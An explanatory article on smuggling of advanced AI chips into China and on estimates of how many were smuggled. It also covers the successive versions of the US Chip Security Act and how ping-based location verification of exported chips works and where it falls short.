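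An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk explains in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. By this measure, a B200 counts as more than two H100s. ChinaTalk warns that the conversion ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
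|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2024–25, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000), the two combined | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| 2024–25, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, meaning that the modellers put the chance of the true number lying inside them at 90 per cent. (Epoch AI's yearly figures don't add up exactly to its total because they are medians of lopsided distributions.)

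Epoch AI combined two methods to make its estimate. The first starts from 12 publicly reported cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, both unfinished, account for almost 90 per cent of that computing power, so the result depends heavily on their outcomes. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales it up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

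This last step causes most of the uncertainty. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, and investigators and journalists have uncovered 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they have uncovered 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in that range plausible and uses a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those rates may be a poor guide to chip smuggling, which could be easier to detect because a server can weigh more than a person and is hard to hide, or harder because investigators have far fewer records than a tax authority.

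The second method multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by how many chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The resulting median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

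The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring because they use different evidence, although some of the same chips appear in both. The agreement between research groups is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI's market model closely follows the CNAS approach.

The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands, but not a figure as precise as "over 450,000". Even the low end would matter. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the top of its range is more than half.

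These estimates leave out chips rented abroad and stop at the end of 2025. Smuggling may have fallen since then, because investigators have disrupted several large operations and the rules on direct sales have loosened, but Epoch AI takes no position on whether it has.

### How investigators have found diverted chips

Besides using tips, intelligence and inspections, BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data and in companies' own disclosures. The Megaspeed inquiry began with this kind of monitoring. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings, since no enforcement system could stop every chip.

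Sellers sometimes visit large customers too, but not always to look for smuggling. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was so big that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of smuggling cases.

American officials have also hidden location trackers in chip shipments. Reuters revealed the practice in August 2025, in a story that ran in The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The shipments contained products from companies including Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Law enforcement has used trackers for decades to follow other controlled goods, such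 as aircraft parts. Trackers can help prosecutors prove who moved a shipment and where.

Agents place trackers only in selected shipments already under investigation, so the devices don't help with a buyer nobody suspects. Repacking can also defeat them. If Company-1's shippers had thrown away a box with a tracker in it, the signal would have stayed in Southeast Asia while the server went on to China.

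## What would the bill require?

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on every export-controlled AI chip that goes abroad, whereas American agents hide trackers only in shipments they already suspect. What counts as a check has changed a lot since 2025, and three versions of the bill matter. Warren co-sponsored the introduced text of May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the House bill and approved the new version, the committee text, on 26 March 2026. Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, offered a further revision, the June 2026 amendment, as an addition to the annual defence bill.

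None of the bill's three versions would require continuous tracking or make chips broadcast their position. The Commerce Department would decide how often anyone checked on them. All three give orders to the Commerce Secretary, who would then write rules for companies. Until those rules came out, companies would have almost nothing to comply with.

### The introduced text

S. 1705's main provision would require Commerce, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, to make every covered chip be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification", meaning checks on where a chip is after export. The chip would need these mechanisms before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

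The bill covers chips that BIS classifies under 3A090 and computers that it classifies under 4A090. It also covers equally powerful products that BIS lists elsewhere for another reason, under related numbers ending in ".z". The requirement would apply regardless of destination. A server bound for Germany would need the same mechanism as one bound for Malaysia, and so would an H200 that BIS had licensed for sale to Alibaba.

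The bill defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as any physical security measure or any that relies on software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or hardware. It names no particular technology. But chips must be "outfitted" with the mechanism, so a physical tag on a server might qualify, while an inspector's visit probably wouldn't.

The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so Commerce couldn't require a technique that hadn't been invented by then. The requirement also applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. A chip already running in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't be covered until its owner sold it or sent it to another country.

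Commerce has the same 180 days to require reports from anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export covered chips. These exporters must promptly tell the head of BIS if they get credible information that a chip is not at the location given in the application, that it has gone to a different user, or that someone has tampered with it or tried to fool the location check. They don't have to look for such information. The duty is also hard to apply to sales that need no licence, like the shipments to Malaysia and Singapore in the Los Angeles smuggling case, because without an application there is no declared location to compare with the real one.

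Within a year, Commerce must also finish a study of mechanisms that go well beyond verifying location. The study must cover ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone has acquired illegally. Such modifications could include a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, although the bill doesn't use the term. For each mechanism, officials must assess the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of creating new security holes and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. If the Secretary finds any of these mechanisms appropriate, Commerce must make them compulsory within two years of finishing the study.

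The bill would also allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current user, and make licence holders supply the information. The Secretary could use these powers to build a nearly complete register of advanced American AI chips abroad.

Starting in the second year, Commerce must review newly developed mechanisms once a year for four years. Each review must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the required mechanisms. This requirement reflects Cotton's argument that security checks would open markets, as does the bill's preamble, which refers to "streamlined and larger shipments" for partner countries.

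Huizenga introduced the House bill, H.R. 3447, on 15 May 2025, a week after Cotton introduced the Senate bill. It had the same duties and deadlines. The only substantive difference was that the House bill did not require Commerce to coordinate its studies with the Defense Secretary, as the Senate bill did. Neither bill set penalties. Commerce would presumably have put the requirements into its existing export regulations, where the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act apply.

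### How inspections became an option

The House sponsors began to loosen the main requirement within months. A July 2025 draft published by the U.S. House of Representatives kept the broad definition of a chip security mechanism but added examples. The first two were periodic on-site audits and periodic certifications by American companies.

Huizenga wrote another draft in late August as an addition to that year's defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) extended the deadline from 180 days to one year and required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one. The new wording could cover an audit, but the chosen mechanism still had to permit location verification. The draft also introduced a waiver and a clause stating that nothing in it required a kill switch. It was plainly unfinished, with a query in square brackets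 about what record Commerce was supposed to maintain and a report on the study of further mechanisms due a year before the study itself.

The committee text of March 2026 no longer has that condition. Rehman (2026) quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post critical of the bill. Within a year, Commerce must consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and then require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. A check under the committee text has to show only that a chip hasn't gone to one of those countries, not where the chip is.

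Commerce can choose among four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- company attestations, in which a company formally states that all the chips it holds are accounted for
- ping-based location verification, which limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place
- other mechanisms that Commerce finds good enough

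Rehman points out that any one of them can satisfy the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, calls the ping-based check the toughest option. The clause on audits does not define "periodic", so Commerce would also decide how often inspectors came and whether they gave notice.

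The committee broadened the reporting duty in one way and narrowed it in another. The introduced text required an exporter to report credible information that something was wrong. The committee text requires companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip hasn't been diverted to a destination of concern, once they have had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. An unexplained loss of contact with a chip would therefore be enough to require a report. But under the introduced text, an exporter who learned that a server had been moved without permission from Johor to Jakarta, or to another company nearby, would have had to report it. The committee text requires a report in those cases only if the check also fails to rule out China or another destination of concern.

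The revised bill gives Commerce two years instead of one to study further mechanisms. Commerce then "may" require those it recommends, where the introduced text used "shall". Rehman calculates that better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law. The record of chips and users remains optional.

Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In the same release, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location verification". That description fits the introduced text, but only some of the mechanisms Commerce could choose under the committee text involve location verification.

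The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee text would cost the federal government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, money Congress would have to provide separately. The estimate doesn't include what companies would pay to comply.

### The June 2026 amendment

Huizenga's amendment of 28 June 2026 keeps the choice of mechanisms but requires a study first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) requires Commerce to begin an assessment on the day the law takes effect and to consult chip companies, security experts and academics. After 210 days, Commerce must report to Congress and name the mechanisms it plans to propose. It must publish draft rules by day 270 and issue the final rule within one year.

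If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027 and the draft rules on 27 September. Commerce would then have about three months to consider comments before the final rule was due at the end of 2027. Under the introduced text, the requirement itself would have been due on 29 June 2027, a month before the first report under the June amendment.

Commerce's report would largely determine the later requirements, because the June amendment requires chip security mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" Commerce has made. The committee text instead requires them "to the maximum extent practicable". Suppose that ping-based checks would work on every H200, but Commerce's report recommends yearly audits because companies prefer them. Under the committee text, a critic could argue that Commerce had done less than was practicable.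 Under the June amendment, the audits would probably be enough. Commerce would find it hard to recommend nothing, because the amendment requires it to find mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling". The mechanisms must also be technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership.

The requirements may differ by region and by company. For example, Commerce could require ping-based checks in Malaysia but accept a company attestation from an American cloud provider with a data centre in Ireland. The draft rules must also address foreign privacy laws that restrict what a company can report and data-localisation laws that require certain data to stay in the country.

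Only an American-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable could make an attestation. An American company or its subsidiary would also have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips and oversees their operation, repair and disposal. Super Micro couldn't have attested for the servers it sold to Company-1, because it had handed them over. The condition about control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it isn't clear whether a foreign company that Commerce considered reliable would have to meet it too.

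The committee text calls for a final rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks to BIS. The June amendment calls for one that "may include" that duty, so Commerce could leave it out. The trigger for a report is otherwise the same, and evidence of tampering still counts.

The June amendment is stronger than the introduced text in one respect. Both let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and user, but the introduced text let it demand information only from holders of export licences or other authorisations. The amendment lets it demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. In a case like Company-1's, BIS could ask the chip designer, the server maker and the warehouse operator for their records, though it might struggle to make a foreign operator comply.

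Further mechanisms remain optional, but Commerce must study them within two years and again in each of the next three years. The list of methods it must examine no longer includes workload verification or ways of altering illegally acquired chips, which were both in the introduced text. The first assessment covers ways to tell whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, which could include remote use, but the requirement that follows concerns only diversion.

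#### The waiver and the penalties

Commerce may waive any of the requirements if its Secretary, together with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, determines that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's other export-control powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips that the requirements don't cover. The amendment requires all three findings, so lost sales alone wouldn't justify a waiver.

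At least 30 days before using the waiver, Commerce must send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis to support it. The amendment does not give members a veto. The August 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but it also required Commerce to first try extending US export rules to the competing foreign chips.

Anyone who breaks the amendment's requirements, or rules based on them, would violate the Export Control Reform Act. As Congress passed it in 2018, that Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation. Civil penalties don't require proof of intent and can reach $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $300,000 server, the civil maximum would be $600,000. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would be far more serious than the fine for a firm like Super Micro.

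The 2018 Act's confidentiality rules would apply as well, including the exception for Congress that Mast and Warren used in 2026.

| | Introduced text (May 2025) | Committee text (March 2026) | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Location verification on every covered chip | Audits, company attestations, ping-based checks or other means that Commerce accepts | The same choice, guided by Commerce's own report; can vary by region and company |
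| Deadline | 180 days | One year | Report at 210 days, draft rules at 270 days, final rule and requirement at one year |
| Reporting | Required when an exporter has credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Required when a check can't rule out diversion to a destination of concern | Same trigger, but Commerce may leave the duty out |
| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; compulsory within two more years if Commerce finds them appropriate | Study within two years; optional | Study within two years; optional |
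| Waiver | None | None in the clauses Rehman quotes | Yes, under strict conditions and with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Coverage | Chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and related numbers | Covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad | Similar classification numbers, but only products for data centres |

### What the amendment leaves out

The June amendment specifies that Commerce would not have to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Commerce also would not have to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. If Commerce chose ping-based checks, companies would have to be able to add them through software or firmware.

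These clauses prevent anyone from reading the amendment as requiring kill switches, but they don't forbid them. A separate clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. The amendment doesn't settle whether BIS could demand a kill switch under the 2018 Act alone.

Several products and companies are exempt. TSMC and other manufacturers don't have to install mechanisms in chips they make but didn't design. The definition of covered chips excludes ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and products not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card powerful enough to fall under the export controls, would have needed location verification under the bill as introduced but is exempt under the June amendment.

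The requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States, so American data centres wouldn't have to prove where their servers are. But servers that a smuggler buys from an American reseller and sends straight to China would have a chip security mechanism only if the manufacturer had built one into every unit, including those for American customers. Nvidia might do that for convenience, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

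One addition would require the Defense Secretary to report every year on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles, uses AI and exploits American chip technology.

### Which version is in the defence bill?

The sponsors are trying to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2027, which is S. 4784 in the Senate and H.R. 8800 in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The senators in charge of the Senate bill were to include the Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment, their package of changes to the bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

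That could mean Cotton's original wording or something close to Huizenga's. PolicyRisk still listed Cotton's bill as "Introduced" in mid-November. But at about the same time, Newsroom America described the act "as drafted" as a choice between inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals, which matches the House versions. The loosened requirement therefore seems more likely to reach the final bill.

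As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final defence bill, though Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that they might do so within days. Until they do, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure whether it requires failed checks to be reported.

### One server, from sale to failed check

To see who would have to do what, suppose the June 2026 amendment became law on 31 December 2026, and Commerce met its deadlines, chose ping-based checks for Malaysia and kept the reporting duty.

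If an American server maker sold a server with eight H200s to a data-centre company in Johor in February 2028, it would need a licence under the November 2026 rule and would name the buyer and the site in its application to BIS. The server would need a working chip security mechanism when it left the country. Nvidia, which designs the chips, would probably supply the firmware, but the amendment leaves Commerce to specify each company's responsibilities.

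When the server arrives, the data centre switches it on. BIS may record the server, its Johor address and the name of its user, and may ask any of the companies involved for the details. From then on, a landmark server sends the chips a message at the interval set by the rule. For three months, the replies come back quickly enough to show that the chips are not in China.

In June the buyer sells the server to a broker. The broker ships it to Shenzhen without a licence, which is already a crime. At the next check, the chips don't respond, or respond too slowly.

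The check may have failed because the data centre had a power cut or a technician took the server offline for repairs. The responsible company therefore has a reasonable time, which the final rule would define, to find out what happened and get the mechanism working again. It could call the data centre or send someone to look. If it still can't rule out that the chips have gone to a destination of concern, it must report the failure to BIS.

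BIS can then demand sales and shipping records, ask for an inspection in Johor or refer the case to prosecutors. The amendment sets no deadline for these steps and doesn't require BIS to investigate every report. It also doesn't direct anyone to disable the server, which could keep training models in Shenzhen while officials review the case.

The server maker could face penalties if it hid the failed check or had exported the server without the required mechanism. It wouldn't violate the amendment just because its customer turned out to be a smuggler.

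If Commerce instead accepted yearly audits in Malaysia, the stolen server might be gone for months before anyone noticed, and the auditor might find a dummy in its place. If Commerce chose ping-based checks but left out the reporting duty, the server maker might know within hours that the chips had stopped responding, but the amendment wouldn't require the company to tell BIS unless BIS asked.

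## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to reply to a message to calculate the farthest away it could be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second can't be in Shenzhen. The method gives only a maximum distance, often well above the actual one, so it can't pinpoint the chip.

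The technique is older than AI chips. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, researchers developed most versions of it to check whether cloud companies were keeping customers' data in the country they had promised. The paper proposed using the technique to enforce export controls.

### A signed reply

The trusted landmark server does the timing, and the chip proves its identity, a step engineers call device attestation. To do this, the chip needs a secret key, which the manufacturer stores inside it, and a certificate containing the matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the chip's signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

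A check goes like this:

1. The landmark server picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts the clock.
2. The ordinary processor in the chip's server receives the number and hands it to the AI chip, which usually can't run the exchange itself.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
4. The reply travels back. The landmark server stops the clock and checks the signature against the certificate.
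5. The landmark server repeats this, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.

The figure of 20 comes from an implementation plan that has the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Messages often queue behind other traffic. Queuing can only lengthen a trip, so the fastest reply is the best guide to the distance.

The number has to be new each time because a smuggler could otherwise prepare the signature in advance. A chip in Shenzhen could sign a known number once, and a laptop in Singapore could then send that signature whenever the landmark server requested it. A new number has to go to the chip and back because only the chip holds the key needed to sign it. The ordinary processor must only pass messages along and never get a copy of the key.

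It also matters whether the chip or the server does the timing. A chip can work out its own position by timing messages to well-known servers. But an owner can set up fake Google servers inside a private data centre, and the chip will calculate that it is 5 milliseconds from Google, as Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Best's solution is to make the servers prove their identity too. If the landmark server does the timing instead, the chip doesn't need an accurate clock.

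### From time to distance

The maximum distance follows from the time:

d ≤ v(T − p)/2

Here d is the distance from the landmark server to the chip, T is the round-trip time, p is the shortest time the chip could take to produce its signature, and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and about 300 in a vacuum.

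A chip in the Johor server from the earlier example might answer a landmark server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds. Ignoring the signing time, the chip is then at most 200 × 2/2 = 200 km away if the signal went by fibre, or 300 km if it travelled at the speed of light. Johor is just across the strait from Singapore, well within both limits.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and no technology could bring that below about 17. Hainan, the Chinese island province closest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds by any technology. A landmark server in Singapore could therefore accept replies that take several times the 2 milliseconds in the example and still rule out practically every data centre in China.

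The verifier must avoid overestimating p. If it assumes that signing takes 1 millisecond but a modified chip signs in 0.2, the chip could be 80 km farther away than the formula indicates. Setting p to zero removes this risk but loosens the distance limit.

The choice of signal speed involves a similar compromise. Internet traffic mostly runs through fibre, so 200 km per millisecond is realistic, but a well-equipped smuggler might use faster radio or laser links. No signal can exceed the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. In an IAPS example based on real network timings, a message from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way. At fibre speed, that puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. At the speed of light, the radius grows to almost 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. After experiments with real timings, IAPS thought the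 stricter speed-of-light assumption might fail to clear legitimately located chips more than half the time.

A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem in this case, because a chip across town could respond in about a millisecond. When several landmark servers are used together, each response time places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

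### Why a slow reply proves nothing

IAPS then supposes that the Japanese owner sells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds, and the circle grows to 4,848 km. It now covers Shanghai but still covers Tokyo, so the reply doesn't show that the chip has moved.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In the data IAPS used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A chip's owner can also deliberately delay a reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because the owner can add delay but can't remove the time the signal needs to travel.

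A ping-based check can therefore either show that a chip is close enough to the landmark server to be outside China or leave its location unknown. It can't show that the chip is in Shenzhen, for example. Under the committee text, a slow reply would count as a failed check, and someone would then have to find out why.

A change in a chip's response time is more informative than a single slow reply. If replies have taken 2 milliseconds for months and suddenly start taking 40, the owner has probably moved the chip or changed the network.

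#### Borders

The method works less well where permitted and forbidden places are close together. Central Hong Kong is about 30 km from central Shenzhen, which adds only 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip by fibre, and ordinary variation in network delays can easily exceed that. That border matters little for the Chip Security Act, because American chip rules count Hong Kong as China. A more relevant case, given by IAPS, is Gdansk in Poland, roughly 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. To show that a chip is in Gdansk, a landmark server there would have to receive its reply within 1 millisecond by fibre, or two thirds of a millisecond if signals could travel at the full speed of light. The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that Taiwan and South Korea need especially dense networks of landmark servers. It also suggests adding satellite positioning at data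 centres near a border.

Checking the location of chips that BIS has licensed for China is even harder. If Alibaba is allowed to run H200s at one data centre in Hangzhou, delays measured from a server in Singapore or Osaka can't show whether the chips are there or elsewhere in eastern China. Landmark servers inside China would help, but Chinese authorities could tamper with them, and the country's internet filtering may lengthen or distort the delays. Even with perfect landmark servers, the method couldn't distinguish the licensed data centre from one across the street.

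### What the checks need

#### Landmark servers

IAPS estimates that at most several dozen landmark servers would be enough to show that chips aren't in restricted countries. A few servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, because these regions are so far from China and Russia. In East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and eastern Europe, one server might cover only one large city or subregion.

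Other estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. The range probably reflects different aims, since locating a chip accurately takes many more servers than confirming that it isn't in China. The network's operator could rent most of the servers from cloud companies.

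A landmark server's network connections matter as well as its location. It works best in a data centre with a direct connection to the internet provider that serves the chip's owner. Otherwise, traffic between the server and the chip may go through another country, even if both are in the same city.

The landmark servers can also time messages to each other. Because the distances between them are known, these timings show how delay relates to distance in the region, which allows a tighter limit on how far away a chip can be than the speed of light alone. The implementation plan suggests setting this limit so that about 95 per cent of the test measurements fall inside it, so it is not a guarantee. A smuggler with a private fibre line could also send messages faster than the public routes that the servers measured, which would make the chip seem closer than it is. The speed-of-light limit is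 therefore safer for ruling out that a chip is in China.

The result can still be correct if one landmark server is faulty or hacked. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a design for proving the location of computers on the internet, adds cryptographic signatures to ordinary pings and combines the pings in a way that tolerates a large fraction of dishonest participants.

#### Keys and firmware

Nvidia's Hopper chips (including the H100 and H200) and its newer Blackwell chips have the necessary keys. The keys are part of Confidential Computing, a feature that lets customers check that their work is running on a genuine, correctly configured chip. Intel (2026) lists the H100 and the Blackwell B200 as chips its service can attest remotely, and NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows how to check all the H100s in a server together. These checks don't cover location, so a manufacturer would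 still have to add the timed exchange.

Location checks are less certain to work on older chips. According to TechInformed, Nvidia plans to offer location estimates in its monitoring software first on Blackwell, which has stronger attestation than Hopper or the earlier Ampere generation. Ampere includes the A100, which is still under export control. IAPS thought AMD's chips probably had suitable security hardware too, but was less sure about them than about Nvidia's.

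Adding the exchange should require a firmware update and a small program to communicate with the landmark servers. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers he didn't think it would be much work for Nvidia. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months, which would fit within the June 2026 amendment's one-year deadline.

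The chip's owner also has to cooperate. Data-centre firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner must allow messages from the landmark servers.

#### How often to check

The bill lets the Commerce Department decide how often to check a chip's location. A daily check would reveal a missing server within about a day, and the network could easily handle more frequent checks because each one consists of a few short messages. One slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, so the implementation plan recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings continue.

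The checks can't begin until someone has installed the chip and connected it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler could divert a chip during shipping or storage without the landmark servers detecting it. Many diverted servers may never be switched on in the country that ordered them. Commerce could set a deadline for a chip's first successful reply after export and count a missed deadline as a failed check.

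#### Data centres without internet

Some data centres are deliberately cut off from the internet, usually for security, so pings can't reach them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says periodic on-site audits are the way to check these sites.

Avellar and Grunewald describe another method that would work there, the random return request. BIS would pick chips by serial number and tell the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to get them back in time. Data centres regularly replace faulty chips (about nine in every 2,000 a year, in one study of A100s and H100s), so taking a few out shouldn't disrupt them much. But the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

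### Tests so far

At least one demonstration has used an export-controlled AI chip, Nvidia's H100, with Google's cloud servers as the landmarks, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither source reports how far off the location estimate was, so the demonstration mainly shows that a chip already on the market can take part in such an exchange.

Alpay and Alpay published measured distances in June 2026. They rented AI chips from cloud providers and tried to confirm the machines' locations without special access. They used timings from measuring points with known coordinates, many of them in RIPE Atlas, a public network of small devices that people around the world host to test internet connections.

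In the first attempt, on a machine in Sofia, the best measurement only put it within 3,168 km of a measuring point. That ruled out New York, Mumbai and Tokyo, but not Reykjavik. They then used 169 probes to time replies from a machine with a B200, and discarded one probe whose timing was physically impossible for its registered location. The nearest of the others got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula means the machine was at most 79 km away. Together, the remaining measurements put the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test.

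A test using almost as many probes placed a machine with an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site. The accuracy differed because of the distance to the nearest usable probe, which could only narrow the V100's location to within 298 km. A few landmark servers close to the chip are therefore more useful than a hundred far away.

Both results assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. Using the speed of light in a vacuum, which is the strict limit, the B200's 79 km becomes about 118 km, which would no longer separate Gdansk from Kaliningrad. A more serious limitation is that the host machine's network connection answered the timed messages, rather than the AI chips, and no chip signed the replies. The test therefore shows how well public measuring points can locate a machine that isn't trying to hide, which is only half of what the bill's ping-based option involves.

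Earlier research on ordinary computers found similar errors. The implementation plan *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites one study that was accurate to 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and another that was nearly as accurate in the United States with 450. IAPS mentions algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. Accuracy of 100 km is enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen, but not to show which data centre in Johor a chip is in.

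#### Identifying a chip without its key

Someone with a laboratory might be able to extract a chip's key and put it in a decoy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In the paper's test, the many processing units inside a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and forms a fingerprint. A random starting number, called the seed, changes how the race runs, so an owner can't replay an old result. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it.

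The researchers tested the fingerprinting method on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive shipping, ageing and temperature changes, or that the method can distinguish thousands of chips.

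Combining fingerprinting with timing is difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varies by just 1 per cent, or if a smuggler finds a way to run the test 1 per cent faster, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds. In that time, a signal could travel 2,900 km through fibre and back, and Shenzhen is less than 2,900 km from Singapore. Signing with a key is far quicker, so keys are still better for timed checks. Fingerprints might serve as an occasional second test of identity.

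### How the other methods compare

Satellite positioning such as GPS is much more precise, with errors of roughly 3 to 100 metres. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them easier to fake. IAPS recounts that one research team built equipment to do this for about $200, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. The signals also don't pass easily through data centre walls. Europe's Galileo satellites now send signals that a receiver can authenticate, which would make faking harder, but owners would have to install antennas.

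Looking up a chip's network address in a public database that matches addresses to places is easier still. But the owner can make the lookup return the wrong country by routing traffic through a machine elsewhere, as people do with a VPN to watch foreign television. IAPS groups this with methods that use nearby Wi-Fi routers and phone masts, which can be accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in good conditions. A server in a data centre usually has no antenna to pick up those signals.

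| Method | Accuracy | Ways to falsify it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based check | About 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the landmark servers | Extracting the chip's key; faster links if the limit assumes fibre | Prototype; needs firmware and landmark servers |
| Satellite positioning | About 3 to 100 m with a clear signal | Fake signals from cheap equipment | Familiar technology, but needs antennas and works badly indoors |
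| Network-address lookup | Varies; often only the city or network provider | A VPN or other relay | Available now |
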